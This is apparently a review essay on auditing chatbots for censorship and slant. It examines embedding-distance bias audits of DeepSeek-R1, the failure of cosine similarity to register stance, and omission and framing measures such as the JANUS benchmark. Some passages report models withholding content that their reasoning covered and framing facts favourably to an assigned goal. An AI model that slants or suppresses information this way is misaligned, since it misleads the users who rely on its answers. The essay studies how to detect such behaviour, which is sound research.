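When half of the chatbots in the pool recite an official position and the other half answer the question, every model has the same score and the test detects nothing. When seven recite the position and one answers, the one that answers has the highest score. Results from real pools are less clear-cut because models refuse at different rates and in different words. Still, a high score alone never shows which side is withholding something, and a low score may mean only that the other models withhold it too.

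Arbabi and Kerschbaum recommend a baseline of varied providers and designs, which helps when a policy belongs to one company. It helps less when a law binds many companies or when developers train on similar data. They concede that no permutation of targets can reveal a bias that the whole pool shares. An auditor could repeat the test with Western, Chinese and mixed baselines and report all the results. For R1, deviation from all three baselines would point to behaviour peculiar to DeepSeek, while deviation from only the Western baseline would suggest a practice common among Chinese developers.

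### How one extreme model hides others

An extreme model also makes the rest of the pool look more uniform than it is. On the China questions, the baseline average is 0.0227 when R1 is the target and so excluded from the baseline. When any other model is the target, the baseline includes R1, which raises the average to about 0.032. The other seven models score between 0.0259 and 0.0287, all below that average.

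A model must be above the pool's average to exceed its baseline, and R1 alone raises that average to 0.0310. Whenever one model is far enough from the rest, all the others fall below their baselines, so these seven models doing so is not the sign of a cohesive pool that Arbabi and Kerschbaum take it to be. They also read the gap between R1's p-value and the next one, which is near 1, as a measure of how clearly R1 stands out. That gap is misleading for the same reason, because R1's presence pushes the other p-values towards 1.

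The Meta questions give an example of what this may conceal. R1 scored 0.0340 against a baseline of 0.0332, which is not a significant difference ($p=0.38$), but Arbabi and Kerschbaum noticed that its scores were elevated in one of the five categories, censorship by Meta. If Meta AI Chat is removed from the pool, and R1 was as far from it as the average model was (0.0520), R1's score falls to about 0.031 and its baseline to about 0.026. The difference grows from 0.0008 to about 0.005, nearly as large as the one that made Claude significant on the US questions. Whether R1 would become significant depends on the per-question scores, which the audit doesn't publish. The judges found no deviation here, but a change confined to ten of the fifty questions could hardly have moved their medians.

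Restoring the minimum margin from *Relative Bias* would make this problem worse. The margin depends on how much the baseline models vary, and including R1 among them raises it from 0.0035 to about 0.031 on the China questions. A second chatbot would then have to deviate almost as much as R1 does for its deviation to count.

Arbabi and Kerschbaum advise auditors to reclassify or exclude a baseline model that is deviant according to both the distance and the judges. On the China questions, R1 is such a baseline whenever another model is the target, but the published tests include it. An auditor assessing the other seven models should remove R1, recompute all the distances and rerun the tests, repeating until no remaining model differs significantly from its peers on both measures.

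## Opposite opinions written in the same words

The audit of chatbots could succeed without measuring stance, because refusals and stock statements also stand out in other ways. To find out whether embedding distance responds to stance itself, researchers have to test it on texts whose similarity in wording doesn't match their similarity in stance. Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026), in *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*, did this with opinions from online deliberation platforms, where participants write statements and vote on those of others. Embeddings could help such a platform group people with similar views and predict votes not yet cast, but only if a statement lies closer to a participant's own text the more the participant agrees with it. Blair and colleagues call this property preferential similarity.

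One participant wrote that something "should be legal" and that religion has no place in politics if people want to be free. Blair and colleagues compared this text with a reversal and a reworded agreement. The reversal changes only "legal" to "illegal" and "no place" to "a place". The reworded agreement says that true freedom requires legislation to stay secular. The table gives each version's similarity to the original under sentence-T5-XL, an open encoder, before and after two repairs described below.

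| Version | Plain cosine | After fine-tuning | After projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal in the same words | 0.87 | 0.79 | −0.74 |
| Agreement in other words | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.99 |

Under plain cosine, the opposite opinion is closer to the original (an embedding distance of 0.13) than the reworded agreement is (0.18). Sentence-T5-XL may still be a reasonable measure of overall similarity, but overall similarity shouldn't be taken for agreement. The reworded agreement no longer says that anything should be legal, so it has lost some of the original's content as well as its wording, and a person asked to judge overall similarity might also hesitate.

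### How the margin splits

Blair and colleagues assume that, on a given topic, a small set of directions in the embedding space carries stance and values. They call this the preference subspace. Each embedding then has a part inside the subspace, marked $S$ here, and a remainder, marked $T$, that holds wording, style and everything else. Let $\mathbf{a}$ be the embedding of the participant's own text, $\mathbf{p}$ that of a statement the participant prefers and $\mathbf{n}$ that of a less preferred one, all of length 1. The margin by which cosine favours the preferred statement is

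$$\cos(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{p})-\cos(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{n})=\underbrace{\mathbf{a}_S\cdot(\mathbf{p}_S-\mathbf{n}_S)}_{\Delta_S}+\underbrace{\mathbf{a}_T\cdot(\mathbf{p}_T-\mathbf{n}_T)}_{\Delta_T}.$$

Cosine adds the preference term $\Delta_S$ and the nuisance term $\Delta_T$ with equal weight, as in the toy example of concept and nuisance, and it ranks the two statements correctly when the sum is positive. In the religion example, the sum is 0.82 − 0.87 = −0.05. If the preference term was positive, the nuisance term must have been below −0.05.

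### Natural and constructed triplets

The data come from 11 collections on three platforms, with 1,462 participants and 3,958 statements. The topics include abortion, campus protests, Brexit, a minimum wage in Seattle and the personalisation of chatbots. Blair and colleagues used the votes and ratings to form 1.46 million natural triplets. Each triplet contains a participant's own text, a statement the participant rated higher and one the participant rated lower. An encoder gets a triplet right if it places the higher-rated statement closer to the participant's text, so guessing would be right half the time. One conversation in Bowling Green supplies 93% of the triplets, so the averages below weight all 11 collections equally.

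For the second test, GPT-4o rewrote participants' texts to construct 875 triplets. It was told to write one version that reversed the position but kept as many words as possible, and another that kept the position but changed as many words as possible. Blair and colleagues used a separate set of 2,000 opinions to measure the Jaccard overlap (the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words in the two texts together) between the rewrites and the originals. It averaged 0.70 for the reversals and 0.12 for the reworded agreements.

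| Encoder | Natural triplets | Constructed triplets |
|---|---|---|
| sentence-T5-XL | 65.2% | 48.3% |
| E5-large-v2 | 60.4% | 26.7% |
| BGE-large | 59.2% | 6.3% |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 57.8% | 8.2% |

On natural triplets, all four encoders do better than chance. On the platforms with yes-or-no votes, participants' approval rate was also 15 to 20 percentage points higher for the fifth of statements closest to their own text than for the farthest fifth. But on constructed triplets, sentence-T5-XL is near chance, and BGE-large places the opposite opinion closer more than 90% of the time.

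Wording may explain the contrast, because people who share an opinion often share a vocabulary. Supporters of a road charge may write about clean air and asthma, while opponents write about taxes and empty shops. When opinion and vocabulary go together, the nuisance term tends to be positive whenever the preference term is, and an encoder can predict votes from vocabulary alone. The constructed triplets make the nuisance term negative, so the same encoder gets the order wrong.

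Blair and colleagues conclude that the apparent preference signal on natural data comes almost entirely from such correlated wording. Their two tests show that wording outweighs stance when the two conflict, but not how much each contributes when they don't. Suppose that the preference term is always 0.02, and that the nuisance term in natural triplets varies around zero with a standard deviation of 0.10. Wording then doesn't help on average, but cosine is still right 57.9% of the time. If constructed triplets move the average nuisance term to −0.16, accuracy falls to 8.1%. These made-up values almost exactly reproduce the results for all-mpnet-base-v2, even though all of the above-chance accuracy on natural data comes from stance in this example.

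### Holding the wording constant

A fairer test of whether cosine similarity responds to stance at all compares an agreement and a reversal that both keep the same share of the original's words. In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) ran this test on short instructions to audit software that uses a cosine threshold to decide whether a rewritten instruction still means the same thing. Each original had four variants, one for each combination of same or opposite decision and close or distant wording. Frias measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen agreement scores higher than a randomly chosen reversal. Guessing would give 0.5.

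Frias compared reversals in similar wording with agreements in different wording, as the constructed triplets do. AUROC was exactly zero in 13 of 18 combinations of encoder setting and task, and at most 0.04 in the others. With wording balanced, the same encoders scored between 0.44 and 0.815. When agreements and reversals both had a wording overlap of about 0.72, the two strongest encoders, one of them a BGE model, reached 0.79 to 0.90. The individual figures are imprecise because the test had only ten pairs in each cell, all labelled by one person. Still, an encoder that captured nothing about the decision would be very unlikely to reach 0.90.

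Ordinary paraphrases give an intermediate result. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, took sentence pairs that people had rated as nearly equivalent, used a program to negate the first sentence of each pair, and measured how often an encoder placed the original closer to its paraphrase than to its negation. BGE-large did so in 79.8% of cases, E5-large-v2 in 76.7% and all-mpnet-base-v2 in 71.5%, compared with 6.3%, 26.7% and 8.2% on the constructed triplets. The rates are probably higher mainly because Cao's paraphrases stay closer to the original's words and content, though the two datasets also differ in other ways.

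Even so, the encoders often fail. Cao's example is the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity", with a paraphrase about a polar bear study that may boost the fight against obesity. Eight of nine encoders put the headline closer to its negation than to the paraphrase, and the ninth had a tie. (The weakness is not new. Mahajan, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *ALIGN-SIM*, tested 13 older encoders and found that most placed a sentence closer to a version with one word replaced by its antonym than to a paraphrase.)

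Cao also repeated the comparison with less similar pairs. When people had rated the pair's similarity between 0.6 and 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, the negation was closer to the original than the second sentence was in 52% of cases. When they had rated it below 0.2, the negation was closer in 99%. Two language models that reach the same verdict usually give different reasons and examples, so their answers are much less alike than paraphrases. A reversed copy of one model's answer would therefore often be closer to it than another model's answer that agrees with it.

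### Fine-tuning on conflicting examples

Blair and colleagues turned the constructed triplets into a repair. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote five opinions, from strong support to strong opposition, on each of 2,000 political and social issues, and GPT-4o rewrote a sample of them into triplets. None of this material came from the 11 collections. The researchers then made small adjustments to the encoder's weights to reduce the loss

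$$\log\left(1+e^{-(\cos(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{p})-\cos(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{n}))}\right),$$

which gets smaller as the reworded agreement moves closer than the reversal. Because shared words point to the wrong answer in these triplets, the encoder can lower its loss by relying on them less. Blair and colleagues prove a version of this. They give the nuisance term a weight $\lambda$, so that the margin is $\Delta_S+\lambda\Delta_T$ and plain cosine has $\lambda=1$. If the nuisance term on average favours the reversal, whatever the preference parts are, then every weight from 0 up to but not including 1 has a lower expected loss than 1.

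Training on 750 triplets raised sentence-T5-XL's accuracy from 48.3% to 80.0% on constructed triplets and from 65.2% to 68.6% on natural ones. On constructed triplets, E5-large-v2 rose from 26.7% to 78.7%, but BGE-large reached only 32.8% and all-mpnet-base-v2 only 27.4%. These last two encoders are therefore still wrong most of the time when wording and stance conflict. Training for longer isn't a simple fix, because it could push $\lambda$ below zero, and the encoder would then treat shared wording as a sign of disagreement.

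The gain on natural triplets is the better guide to practical value, because GPT-4o wrote the constructed test triplets from the same instructions as the training triplets. That gain is real but modest. With each participant weighted equally, accuracy rose by 2.0 points, improving for 52% of participants and falling for 31%. Blair and colleagues also checked whether the conflict between wording and stance was necessary. When they trained on triplets in which the agreement kept the original's words and the opposing text didn't, accuracy still reached 71.1% on constructed triplets but fell to 64.3% on natural ones. Training on opposite stances therefore seems to produce much of the improvement on constructed triplets even without the conflict, which adds about nine points.

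### A projection learned from votes

The other repair leaves the encoder frozen. For each collection, Blair and colleagues learned a matrix $L$ that reduces an embedding to 20 numbers, and scored a statement $\mathbf{x}$ for a participant by

$$-\left\|L^{\top}\mathbf{a}-L^{\top}\mathbf{x}\right\|^2,$$

the negative squared distance between the reduced vectors. They adjusted $L$ until the statements that participants preferred scored higher, then tested it on other participants. Accuracy rose to 77.6% on natural triplets and 81.1% on constructed ones, although the matrix had not seen any constructed triplets in training. About 50 labelled triplets on a topic were enough to outperform the fine-tuned encoder on natural data, and accuracy levelled off at about 1,000.

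Some of the 77.6% accuracy may reflect which statements are generally popular. The three survey collections contain only five to ten statements each, so a matrix can learn that people tend to like a particular statement regardless of their own opinions. The formula makes this possible because its term $-\|L^{\top}\mathbf{x}\|^2$ is the same for every participant. But when Blair and colleagues used a score without that term, accuracy was 77.9% on natural triplets and 73.3% on constructed ones, far above the 48.3% of plain cosine. Popularity is therefore unlikely to explain most of the improvement.

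The projected distances also track the strength of agreement better than plain cosine does. In the two abortion surveys, participants rated statements from 0 to 6. Using the projection instead of plain cosine raised the rank correlation with these ratings from 0.44 to 0.63 in one survey and from 0.42 to 0.72 in the other. In the chatbot survey the correlation rose less, from 0.25 to 0.33, perhaps because preferences about personalisation divide people less clearly.

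### Present in the vector, but not read out by cosine

A projection of a frozen embedding can discard information but cannot add any about a text it wasn't trained on. If it recovers stance from new texts, their vectors must already contain it. Blair and colleagues' result therefore supports distinguishing what an embedding contains from what plain cosine measures. In sentence-T5-XL, a simple linear map can find stance, but cosine combines it with hundreds of other directions in which wording can outweigh it. A more flexible, nonlinear map did worse, scoring 66.5% on constructed triplets, so the linear map's success doesn't depend on using a powerful classifier to infer stance.

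Cao found much the same for negation. Cosine similarity is a sum of contributions from each coordinate of the embedding. Cao calculated how much more each coordinate contributed, on average over the training examples, to similarity with a paraphrase than to similarity with a negation, and gave more weight to coordinates where this difference was larger. Cao tested the method on SemAntoNeg, a benchmark where the encoder must pick the true paraphrase from three candidates that combine negations and antonyms. With weights learned from 1,000 examples, the average accuracy of eight recent encoders rose from 59% to 75%, and BGE-large rose from 65% to 81%. All-mpnet-base-v2 rose from 32%, about chance, to only 46%, so some encoders may capture too little of the distinction for this method to recover.

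*Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026), which studies the text encoders of models that match captions to images, helps explain how a clear signal of negation can have little effect on embedding distance. It subtracts the embedding of "X" from that of "not X" for many concepts. The differences point in similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.62 between them, so the encoder represents negation fairly consistently. But their length is only 31% of an embedding's. For vectors of length 1, a difference of 0.31 corresponds to a cosine of about 0.95, or an embedding distance of 0.05. Different wording can easily produce a larger distance.

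Both the projection and the reweighting need labelled examples, which is a drawback for an evaluator. Someone has to say which answers agree before the program can find the directions that separate opposing ones, and Blair and colleagues had to learn a new matrix for each collection. An auditor could have people or an LLM judge label a few hundred answers on a topic, then apply a projection to the rest. That would still take much less labelling than judging every pair, but errors in the labels would make the distances less accurate.

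### Asking the encoder for a stance

Some encoders accept a written instruction, but this doesn't appear to make labels unnecessary. In *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval*, Sparacino, Toni and Dejl (2026) gave three encoders a claim and an instruction to find arguments that support it or attack it, then retrieved the arguments with the highest cosine similarity. With Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a large recent encoder, 39.7% of the retrieved arguments were about the right claim but took the wrong side. If supporting and attacking arguments are equally common, an encoder that ignored the instruction would be wrong about half the time. Removing the stance word from the instruction changed the similarity to wrong-side arguments by only 0.036 on average.

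On another test set, 41.1% of Instructor-XL's retrievals came from the wrong side. Instructor-XL belongs to the same family as the main encoder in Arbabi and Kerschbaum's audit, so an auditor can't assume that the audit's instruction made the distance specific to censorship. Blair and colleagues also found no benefit from instructing an encoder based on Qwen2 to look for statements with the same stance and values. It was right on 53.8% of natural triplets, the same as with its standard instruction for web search.

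Fine-tuning reduced Qwen3-Embedding-8B's stance errors from 39.7% to 2%, but caused what Sparacino and colleagues call topical collapse: the encoder more often retrieved arguments that took the requested side of a different claim. On a set of arguments written by GPT-5, these off-topic results rose from 5.6% to 12.9%. Adding off-topic and artificially reversed arguments to the training data as wrong answers partly solved the problem for Qwen3-Embedding-8B. But when Instructor-XL was trained on off-topic examples, its stance errors rose again, from 17.5% to 31.4%. Topical collapse should matter less when comparing models, since their answers all respond to the same prompt. It could still hide an answer that changes the subject, which is a common way to evade a question.

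### From people's opinions to models' answers

The constructed triplets are adversarial. GPT-4o was told to make the wording misleading, and few pairs of real answers would look like a text and its near-copy with the conclusion reversed, so there is good reason not to treat 6.3% as BGE-large's accuracy in ordinary use. But the stance errors that Sparacino and colleagues found don't depend on copied wording. In their training data, arguments on opposite sides of a claim had an average overlap of only 0.09. And a test of discriminant validity has to separate stance from wording, even if the two usually occur together.

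It also matters that people wrote the opinions. Their votes depend on more than stance, and some participants wrote too little for any encoder to predict their votes. When Blair and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 913 errors of the fine-tuned encoder, it attributed 20.5% to this lack of information and 61% to surface similarity. Accuracy on natural triplets therefore probably understates how well the encoders would do if participants' views were clearer. The constructed triplets have less of this problem, and a language model wrote two of the three texts in each.

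*Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) provides more direct evidence from language models' answers to factual questions. In one set of 1,000 pairs, contradictory answers had an average cosine similarity of 0.91 under a separate sentence encoder. Classifiers trained to detect whether one text implies another gave an average score of only 0.29 to answers that meant the same but differed in wording or detail. Replacing cosine similarity with such a classifier would therefore miss fewer contradictions but report more false ones. These answers disagreed about facts, and the results might not hold for verdicts on a contested issue.

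Longer answers could make disagreement easier or harder to detect. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) reports a cosine similarity of 0.96 between the embeddings of a 44-word sentence about research grants and a copy with "very well" added. Negating one of them raises the similarity to 0.98. In a longer answer, a one-sentence verdict would probably affect the embedding even less. But a model that opposes a road charge may spend most of its answer on the harm to shops and commuters, so its stance affects nearly every sentence. Embedding distance would detect that disagreement through the choice of reasons. It would miss the disagreement between two models that list the same arguments for and against and differ only in their conclusions.

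Averaging over many prompts gives an auditor some protection against errors on single answers. If an encoder is right 57.8% of the time and its errors are independent, a majority vote over 100 prompts will be right about 93% of the time. But errors caused by a chatbot's recurring style are not independent, so averaging does not remove them.

The results probably carry over best to pools of different chatbots, which can agree in very different words, and less well to one model answering under two system prompts or on two hosts. For either, an auditor can apply Frias's design to the actual answers by having a model rewrite each one with the same and the opposite verdict, in both close and distant wording. If opposite verdicts give larger distances than matching ones at both levels of wording, the encoder can detect stance in that material. A fixed cut-off for disagreement would need a further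 check, because the best cut-off in Frias's test differed by 0.11 to 0.56 in cosine between close and distant wording.

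## Left-out facts and changed emphasis

Two answers can differ without contradicting each other, because one leaves out a fact or because they emphasize the same facts differently. To detect an omission, an auditor needs some record of what the answer could have included. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, used the reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 writes out before it answers as this record, and looked for content that appears in the reasoning but not in the answer. The cross-provider audit compared R1 with other chatbots, whereas this comparison stays within one model and runs in one direction, from reasoning to answer.

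### What DeepSeek-R1 reasons about and then leaves out

The topics came from China Digital Times, which archives articles censored in China. Qiu and colleagues used DeepSeek's API to ask R1, in Mandarin, to comment on 646 of them. Another 20 topics unrelated to China, such as global warming and the 2023 Maui wildfires, served as a baseline. All the answers date from February and March 2025.

Neither of their two main measures uses a learned embedding. The first counts keywords. A program splits the topic into words, counts them in the reasoning and in the answer, and computes

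$$\text{relevance}=100\times\frac{\text{topic words in the answer}}{\text{topic words in the reasoning}}.$$

The second is a cosine similarity between TF-IDF vectors, which have one coordinate for each word and give more weight to words that occur in fewer texts. It measures shared vocabulary, because synonyms count as different words, though Qiu and colleagues call it semantic similarity.

R1 gave no answer on 12 topics (1.9%), returning an error message for four and an empty reply for eight. On another 72 topics (11.1%), the reasoning contained at least one of the topic's keywords but the answer contained none. Neither happened on any baseline topic. Relevance scores were lower for the sensitive topics than for the baseline, both for specific events ($p=0.001$) and for broader themes ($p=0.029$).

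An answer with no keywords is good evidence that R1 changed the subject. A partial loss is weaker evidence, because reasoning tends to repeat the wording of the question, while an answer can refer to the same event by a synonym or a pronoun. The score also can't detect anything that R1 leaves out of its reasoning. In the censored English prompts that Naseh and colleagues collected, R1 usually skipped its reasoning, so this method would have nothing to compare.

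For the cosine measure, Qiu and colleagues prompted DeepSeek-V3 with R1's reasoning and treated the result as the answer R1 should have given. They assumed that R1 passes its reasoning to a base model that writes the answer. But R1 writes both itself, so V3's text is a different model's response, not an uncensored version of R1's.

The two measures single out different subjects. Refusals and complete keyword losses were most frequent for the legal system, politics and history. Similarity was significantly below the baseline for COVID-19, social rights and the environment. No environmental topic had a refusal or a complete keyword loss, whereas about a quarter of the historical topics did, yet no similarity score in the history group fell below 0.40. Qiu and colleagues suggest that R1's reasoning on history may already have drifted from the prompt, and V3's text would then have drifted with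 it. High similarity can therefore mean that both texts leave out the same thing. (Some of the groups are small, with 19 topics on history and 15 on the environment, so chance may also play a part.)

The published formula has a further problem. It weights each word by

$$\log\frac{N}{1+n_t},$$

where $N$ is the number of texts, here two, and $n_t$ is how many of them contain the word. A word found in only one of the two texts gets a weight of $\log(2/2)=0$. Taken literally, the formula ignores exactly those words that one answer omits. Common software adds constants that prevent this, and Qiu and colleagues describe all their weights as non-negative, which the published formula would not produce, so they probably used such a version.

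Because a similarity score doesn't reveal what is missing, the audit also lists words that appeared in V3's text but not in R1's answer. For specific events, "transparency" was missing in 52 cases and a word for facts or evidence in 58. These lists are the most informative part of the audit because they identify the missing content. However, they also include "review", "suggestion", "objective" and "improve", which a model might well write when giving feedback on a piece of reasoning. Some of the missing words may therefore result from the way V3 was prompted rather than from suppression. Matching lists for the baseline topics would help to separate the two, but the audit doesn't include them.

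### The arithmetic of a missing sentence

Replacing word counts with a learned embedding would solve the problem of synonyms but not omission. Embedding distance is symmetric, since $\cos(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{b})=\cos(\mathbf{b},\mathbf{a})$. If one answer is a copy of another with a sentence removed, the distance between them doesn't show which is shorter, or whether someone cut or added the sentence.

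The distance is also likely to be very small, because pooling averages the missing sentence with all the others. Suppose that an answer has ten sentences, each with a vector $\mathbf{v}_i$ of length 1, and that any two of these vectors have a cosine of 0.5. Suppose also that the answer's embedding is their average. The sum $\mathbf{S}$ points in the same direction as the average, so it gives the same cosines and is easier to work with. Its squared length is $10+90\times0.5=55$. Without the tenth sentence, the sum $\mathbf{S}'$ has a squared length of $9+72\times0.5=45$. The dot product of the two sums is $55-(1+9\times0.5)=49.5$, which gives

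$$\cos(\mathbf{S},\mathbf{S}')=\frac{49.5}{\sqrt{55\times45}}\approx0.995,$$

or an embedding distance of 0.005.

Now suppose that someone rewords all ten sentences without leaving anything out. Each new sentence has a cosine of 0.9 with its own original, and the cosine between any two different sentences, old or new, is still 0.5. The new sum $\mathbf{U}$ also has a squared length of 55, so

$$\cos(\mathbf{S},\mathbf{U})=\frac{10\times0.9+90\times0.5}{55}=\frac{54}{55}\approx0.982.$$

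The distance is 0.018, more than three times the distance for the omission. The table adds some other changes to the same ten sentences.

| Change to the answer | Embedding distance |
|---|---|
| Drop one sentence | 0.005 |
| Drop three sentences | 0.019 |
| Drop five sentences | 0.043 |
| Reword all ten, each in its own way | 0.018 |
| Reword all ten, each shifted in the same new direction | 0.163 |

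An omission also gets harder to detect as the answer gets longer. With $n$ sentences and a pairwise cosine of $c$, dropping one gives a distance of approximately

$$\frac{1-c}{2n\,(1+(n-2)c)}.$$

For twenty sentences and a cosine of 0.5, this is 0.00125, a quarter of the distance for ten.

The result depends on the assumptions. Dropping a sentence unlike the others moves the average further, but even if the tenth sentence had a cosine of zero with the other nine, dropping it would give a distance of only 0.011. The calculation doesn't weight sentences by importance, so a warning about a drug's side effects counts as much as a remark about its packaging.

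The last row of the table is relevant to framing. When sentences change in different ways, the changes partly cancel in the average, but when they all change in the same way, the changes add up. A consistent slant or a consistently cheerful tone could therefore produce a much larger distance than an omission, and the distance would be the same for both.

### Experiments that delete text

Real encoders mix information between sentences before pooling, so the averaging assumption needs testing. Lee, Goel and Ramchandran (2024), in *Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models*, removed sentences from 1,000 texts, including product reviews, essays and medical abstracts. When they removed half of each text's sentences, taken from the middle, the median cosine similarity between the embeddings before and after was still 0.95. The arithmetic above gives 0.957 for dropping five sentences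 out of ten, which is surprisingly close given how much the texts vary in length.

Lee and colleagues also tried to reconstruct each text's embedding as a weighted sum of its sentences' embeddings. The weighted sum explained 88% of the variance on average, so it is a reasonable approximation. Equal weights are less realistic, because earlier sentences tended to have larger weights. Removing the first half of a text lowered the median similarity by 10.6% relative to removing the last half. Dropping a caveat from the end of an answer will therefore tend to change the embedding less than dropping it from the opening.

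Newer encoders also respond to missing text. In *SAGE*, Goel, Lee and Ramchandran (2025) removed 15%, 50% or 90% of the tokens from documents and checked how closely similarity followed a set curve, $1/(1+p)$, where $p$ is the share removed. A perfect match scores 1. Averaged over six collections, Cohere's embed-v4.0 scored 0.866, slightly above the 0.850 for Jaccard word overlap, while Google's gemini-embedding-001 scored 0.746. Jaccard overlap clearly beats the embeddings in the paper's overall results for sensitivity to changed content, but mostly because of a separate test that inserted filler text. The curve depends only on how much text is missing, so a measure can score well even if it doesn't reflect whether the missing part was important.

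A difference in a single fact is harder to detect. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, built 80 pairs of meeting summaries that differ in one fact. In one pair, "nearly three quarters of primary schools" becomes "a large share of primary schools". They used AUROC, where 0.5 is chance, to measure how well several methods could tell the complete summaries from the incomplete ones. A method they adapted from earlier work, which embeds the source and the summary and looks for parts of the source that the summary doesn't cover, scored 0.501. The best method that used only the texts, a classifier that tests whether the summary implies the fact, scored 0.640.

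Karkehabadi and colleagues' own method changes the fact in the source and measures how much this lowers the probability a language model assigns to the unchanged summary. The drop should be larger if the summary contains the fact. AUROC reached 0.825 with several alternative facts per summary. The simpler version with one alternative scored between 0.713 and 0.779, but this fell to between 0.591 and 0.624 when they subtracted the effect of harmless paraphrases. Small omissions are therefore difficult for other methods too. The result for the embedding method they tested gives little reason to expect a plain distance between two answers to detect a single missing figure, although that method isn't itself such a distance.

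These experiments all use documents or summaries. There appears to be no published experiment that deletes or reframes content in chatbots' answers and measures the change in embedding distance. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) offers suitable material for testing deletion. It used a language model to make two edited versions of each answer, one without the single most important piece of information and one with that information wrong. It scored them by counting claims, not with embeddings. The edits also removed more than intended, since open-ended answers fell from about 29 claims to 20. A test of embedding distance on these pairs would therefore also need a version of each answer with an equally long but unimportant passage deleted, because a larger distance might otherwise reflect only the lost length.

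### How JANUS measures selection and framing

*JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) supplies the facts for each answer, so there is no need to work out what the answer could have included. Each of its 160 scenarios describes someone facing a decision, such as a family choosing health insurance, and lists three facts in favour of an option and three against. A model summarises the option twice, from the same facts in the same order. One set of instructions asks for a summary that uses only the facts provided. The other gives the model an institutional role and a goal, such as an enrolment specialist trying to get more families to join a programme. Giannouris and colleagues tested 12 configurations of GPT, DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen models.

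A program then splits each answer into sentences and list items, and Qwen3-8B, a small open model, records which of the six facts each one expresses. This is sentence-to-fact matching. If $I^{+}$ is the set of favourable facts that appear anywhere in the answer and $I^{-}$ the set of adverse ones, the selection score is

$$\psi_{\text{sel}}=\frac{|I^{+}|}{3}-\frac{|I^{-}|}{3}.$$

The omission score is zero when both sides are equally represented, and leaving out one adverse fact raises it by a third. To score framing, Qwen3-8B compares each matched sentence with the original fact. It assigns 1 if the wording makes the goal look more attractive than a neutral statement would, −1 if less attractive, and 0 otherwise. The framing score is the average over all matches.

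The reported effect is the score of the version with a goal minus the score of the neutral version, so a model's usual tone cancels out. JANUS measures three further dimensions similarly. The table gives the average and range of the effect across the 12 configurations.

| Dimension | What a positive effect means | Average | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Coverage tilts towards favourable facts | 0.006 | −0.004 to 0.031 |
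| Emphasis | Favourable facts get a larger share of the text | 0.056 | −0.028 to 0.146 |
| Ordering | Favourable facts come earlier | 0.106 | 0.035 to 0.171 |
| Specificity | More of the supplied numbers are missing | 0.016 | −0.005 to 0.039 |
| Framing | The wording is more favourable to the goal | 0.202 | 0.146 to 0.305 |

The framing effect was significant for every configuration and the ordering effect for 11 of them. An effect of 0.202 is equivalent to about one in five matched sentences moving from neutral to favourable wording. Selection of facts hardly changed. The share of answers that included all six facts fell from 96.8% to 92.9%, and coverage fell slightly more for adverse facts (1.08 percentage points) than for favourable ones (0.45).

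These low rates of omission probably don't carry over to ordinary questions. The models only had to summarise six short facts, whereas a chatbot answering a question about Chinese politics has to choose from everything it has learned.

Two answers about an insurance plan show the framing effect. Both contain all six facts, so a check for missing facts would find nothing wrong with either. One fact is an annual limit of $8,900 on what the family pays. The neutral answer calls this limit high, while the other describes it as "just $8,900". The second answer also presents the lack of ordinary cover outside the plan's network as an "emergency safety net".

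### How reliable the matching and framing scores are

Giannouris and colleagues manually checked 100 sentences for matching and another 100 sentence-fact pairs for framing. Each sentence in the matching audit required six yes-or-no decisions, one for each fact, and Qwen3-8B agreed with the manual labels on 587 of the 600 (kappa 0.881). Most of these decisions were easy because a sentence usually expresses few of the six facts. Qwen3-8B found 54 of the 65 matches in the manual labels, or 83%. A missed match could make a fact look omitted, but the high coverage rates suggest that this rarely happened, probably because answers often mention a fact more than once.

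Framing was harder to score. Qwen3-8B gave the same label as the manual audit in 79 of the 100 cases, with a kappa of 0.685, and its errors tended towards the favourable label. Of the 33 pairs it labelled favourable, the manual audit found 25 favourable, six neutral and two unfavourable. If the labels have the same errors in the full data, correcting for them reduces the average framing effect from 0.202 to between about 0.14 and 0.18. But with Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, the effect grew from 0.185 to 0.294 for Qwen3-8B's answers and from 0.234 to 0.315 for Llama-3.1-8B's. The direction of the effect is therefore much better established than its size.

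Two annotators compared the answers in the 25 pairs with the highest overall scores and the 25 with the lowest, without knowing which answer was written with the goal. In 56% of judgments on the high-scoring pairs and 14% on the low-scoring ones, they found that the answer written with the goal gave a more favourable impression than the facts warranted. The overall score averages all five dimensions, so this result supports the measure as a whole more than the framing score alone.

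A single embedding distance between the two insurance answers would combine the changes in wording with the second answer's headings, its sales pitch and an invented claim about low premiums. Sentence-to-fact matching separates these. It can show that an answer includes all six facts, puts the favourable ones first and softens the adverse ones, and it identifies the sentences responsible. Embedding distance might still correlate with these changes. Giannouris and colleagues have released their corpus and code, so a researcher could test this by computing the distance for every pair and measuring how much of its variation the five scores explain after controlling for length.

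### Matching sentences without a list of facts

An auditor can also compare embeddings sentence by sentence, which, unlike a single distance, can give a different result in each direction. For each sentence in answer A, the auditor finds the most similar sentence in answer B and records the cosine, then repeats this from B to A. In the ten-sentence example, the dropped sentence has a best match of only 0.5, while the other nine have matches of 1. The average is 0.95 from the complete answer to the shortened one and 1 in the other direction, so the auditor learns which answer is incomplete and which sentence is missing. Rewording gives an average of about 0.9 in both directions.

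This works only if a whole sentence is missing. When "nearly three quarters" becomes "a large share", the two sentences still match closely, and a sentence with its meaning reversed may match the original even more closely. The auditor would need a language model or an entailment classifier to check the closest matches.

For ordinary questions, someone also has to decide which facts belong in an answer. *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (2025) uses a collection of reference texts. One of its methods generates questions about the facts in these texts, answers them from both the texts and the model's output, and compares the answers. This can detect missing facts, but an omission isn't always a fault, because a good answer leaves out most of what is known.

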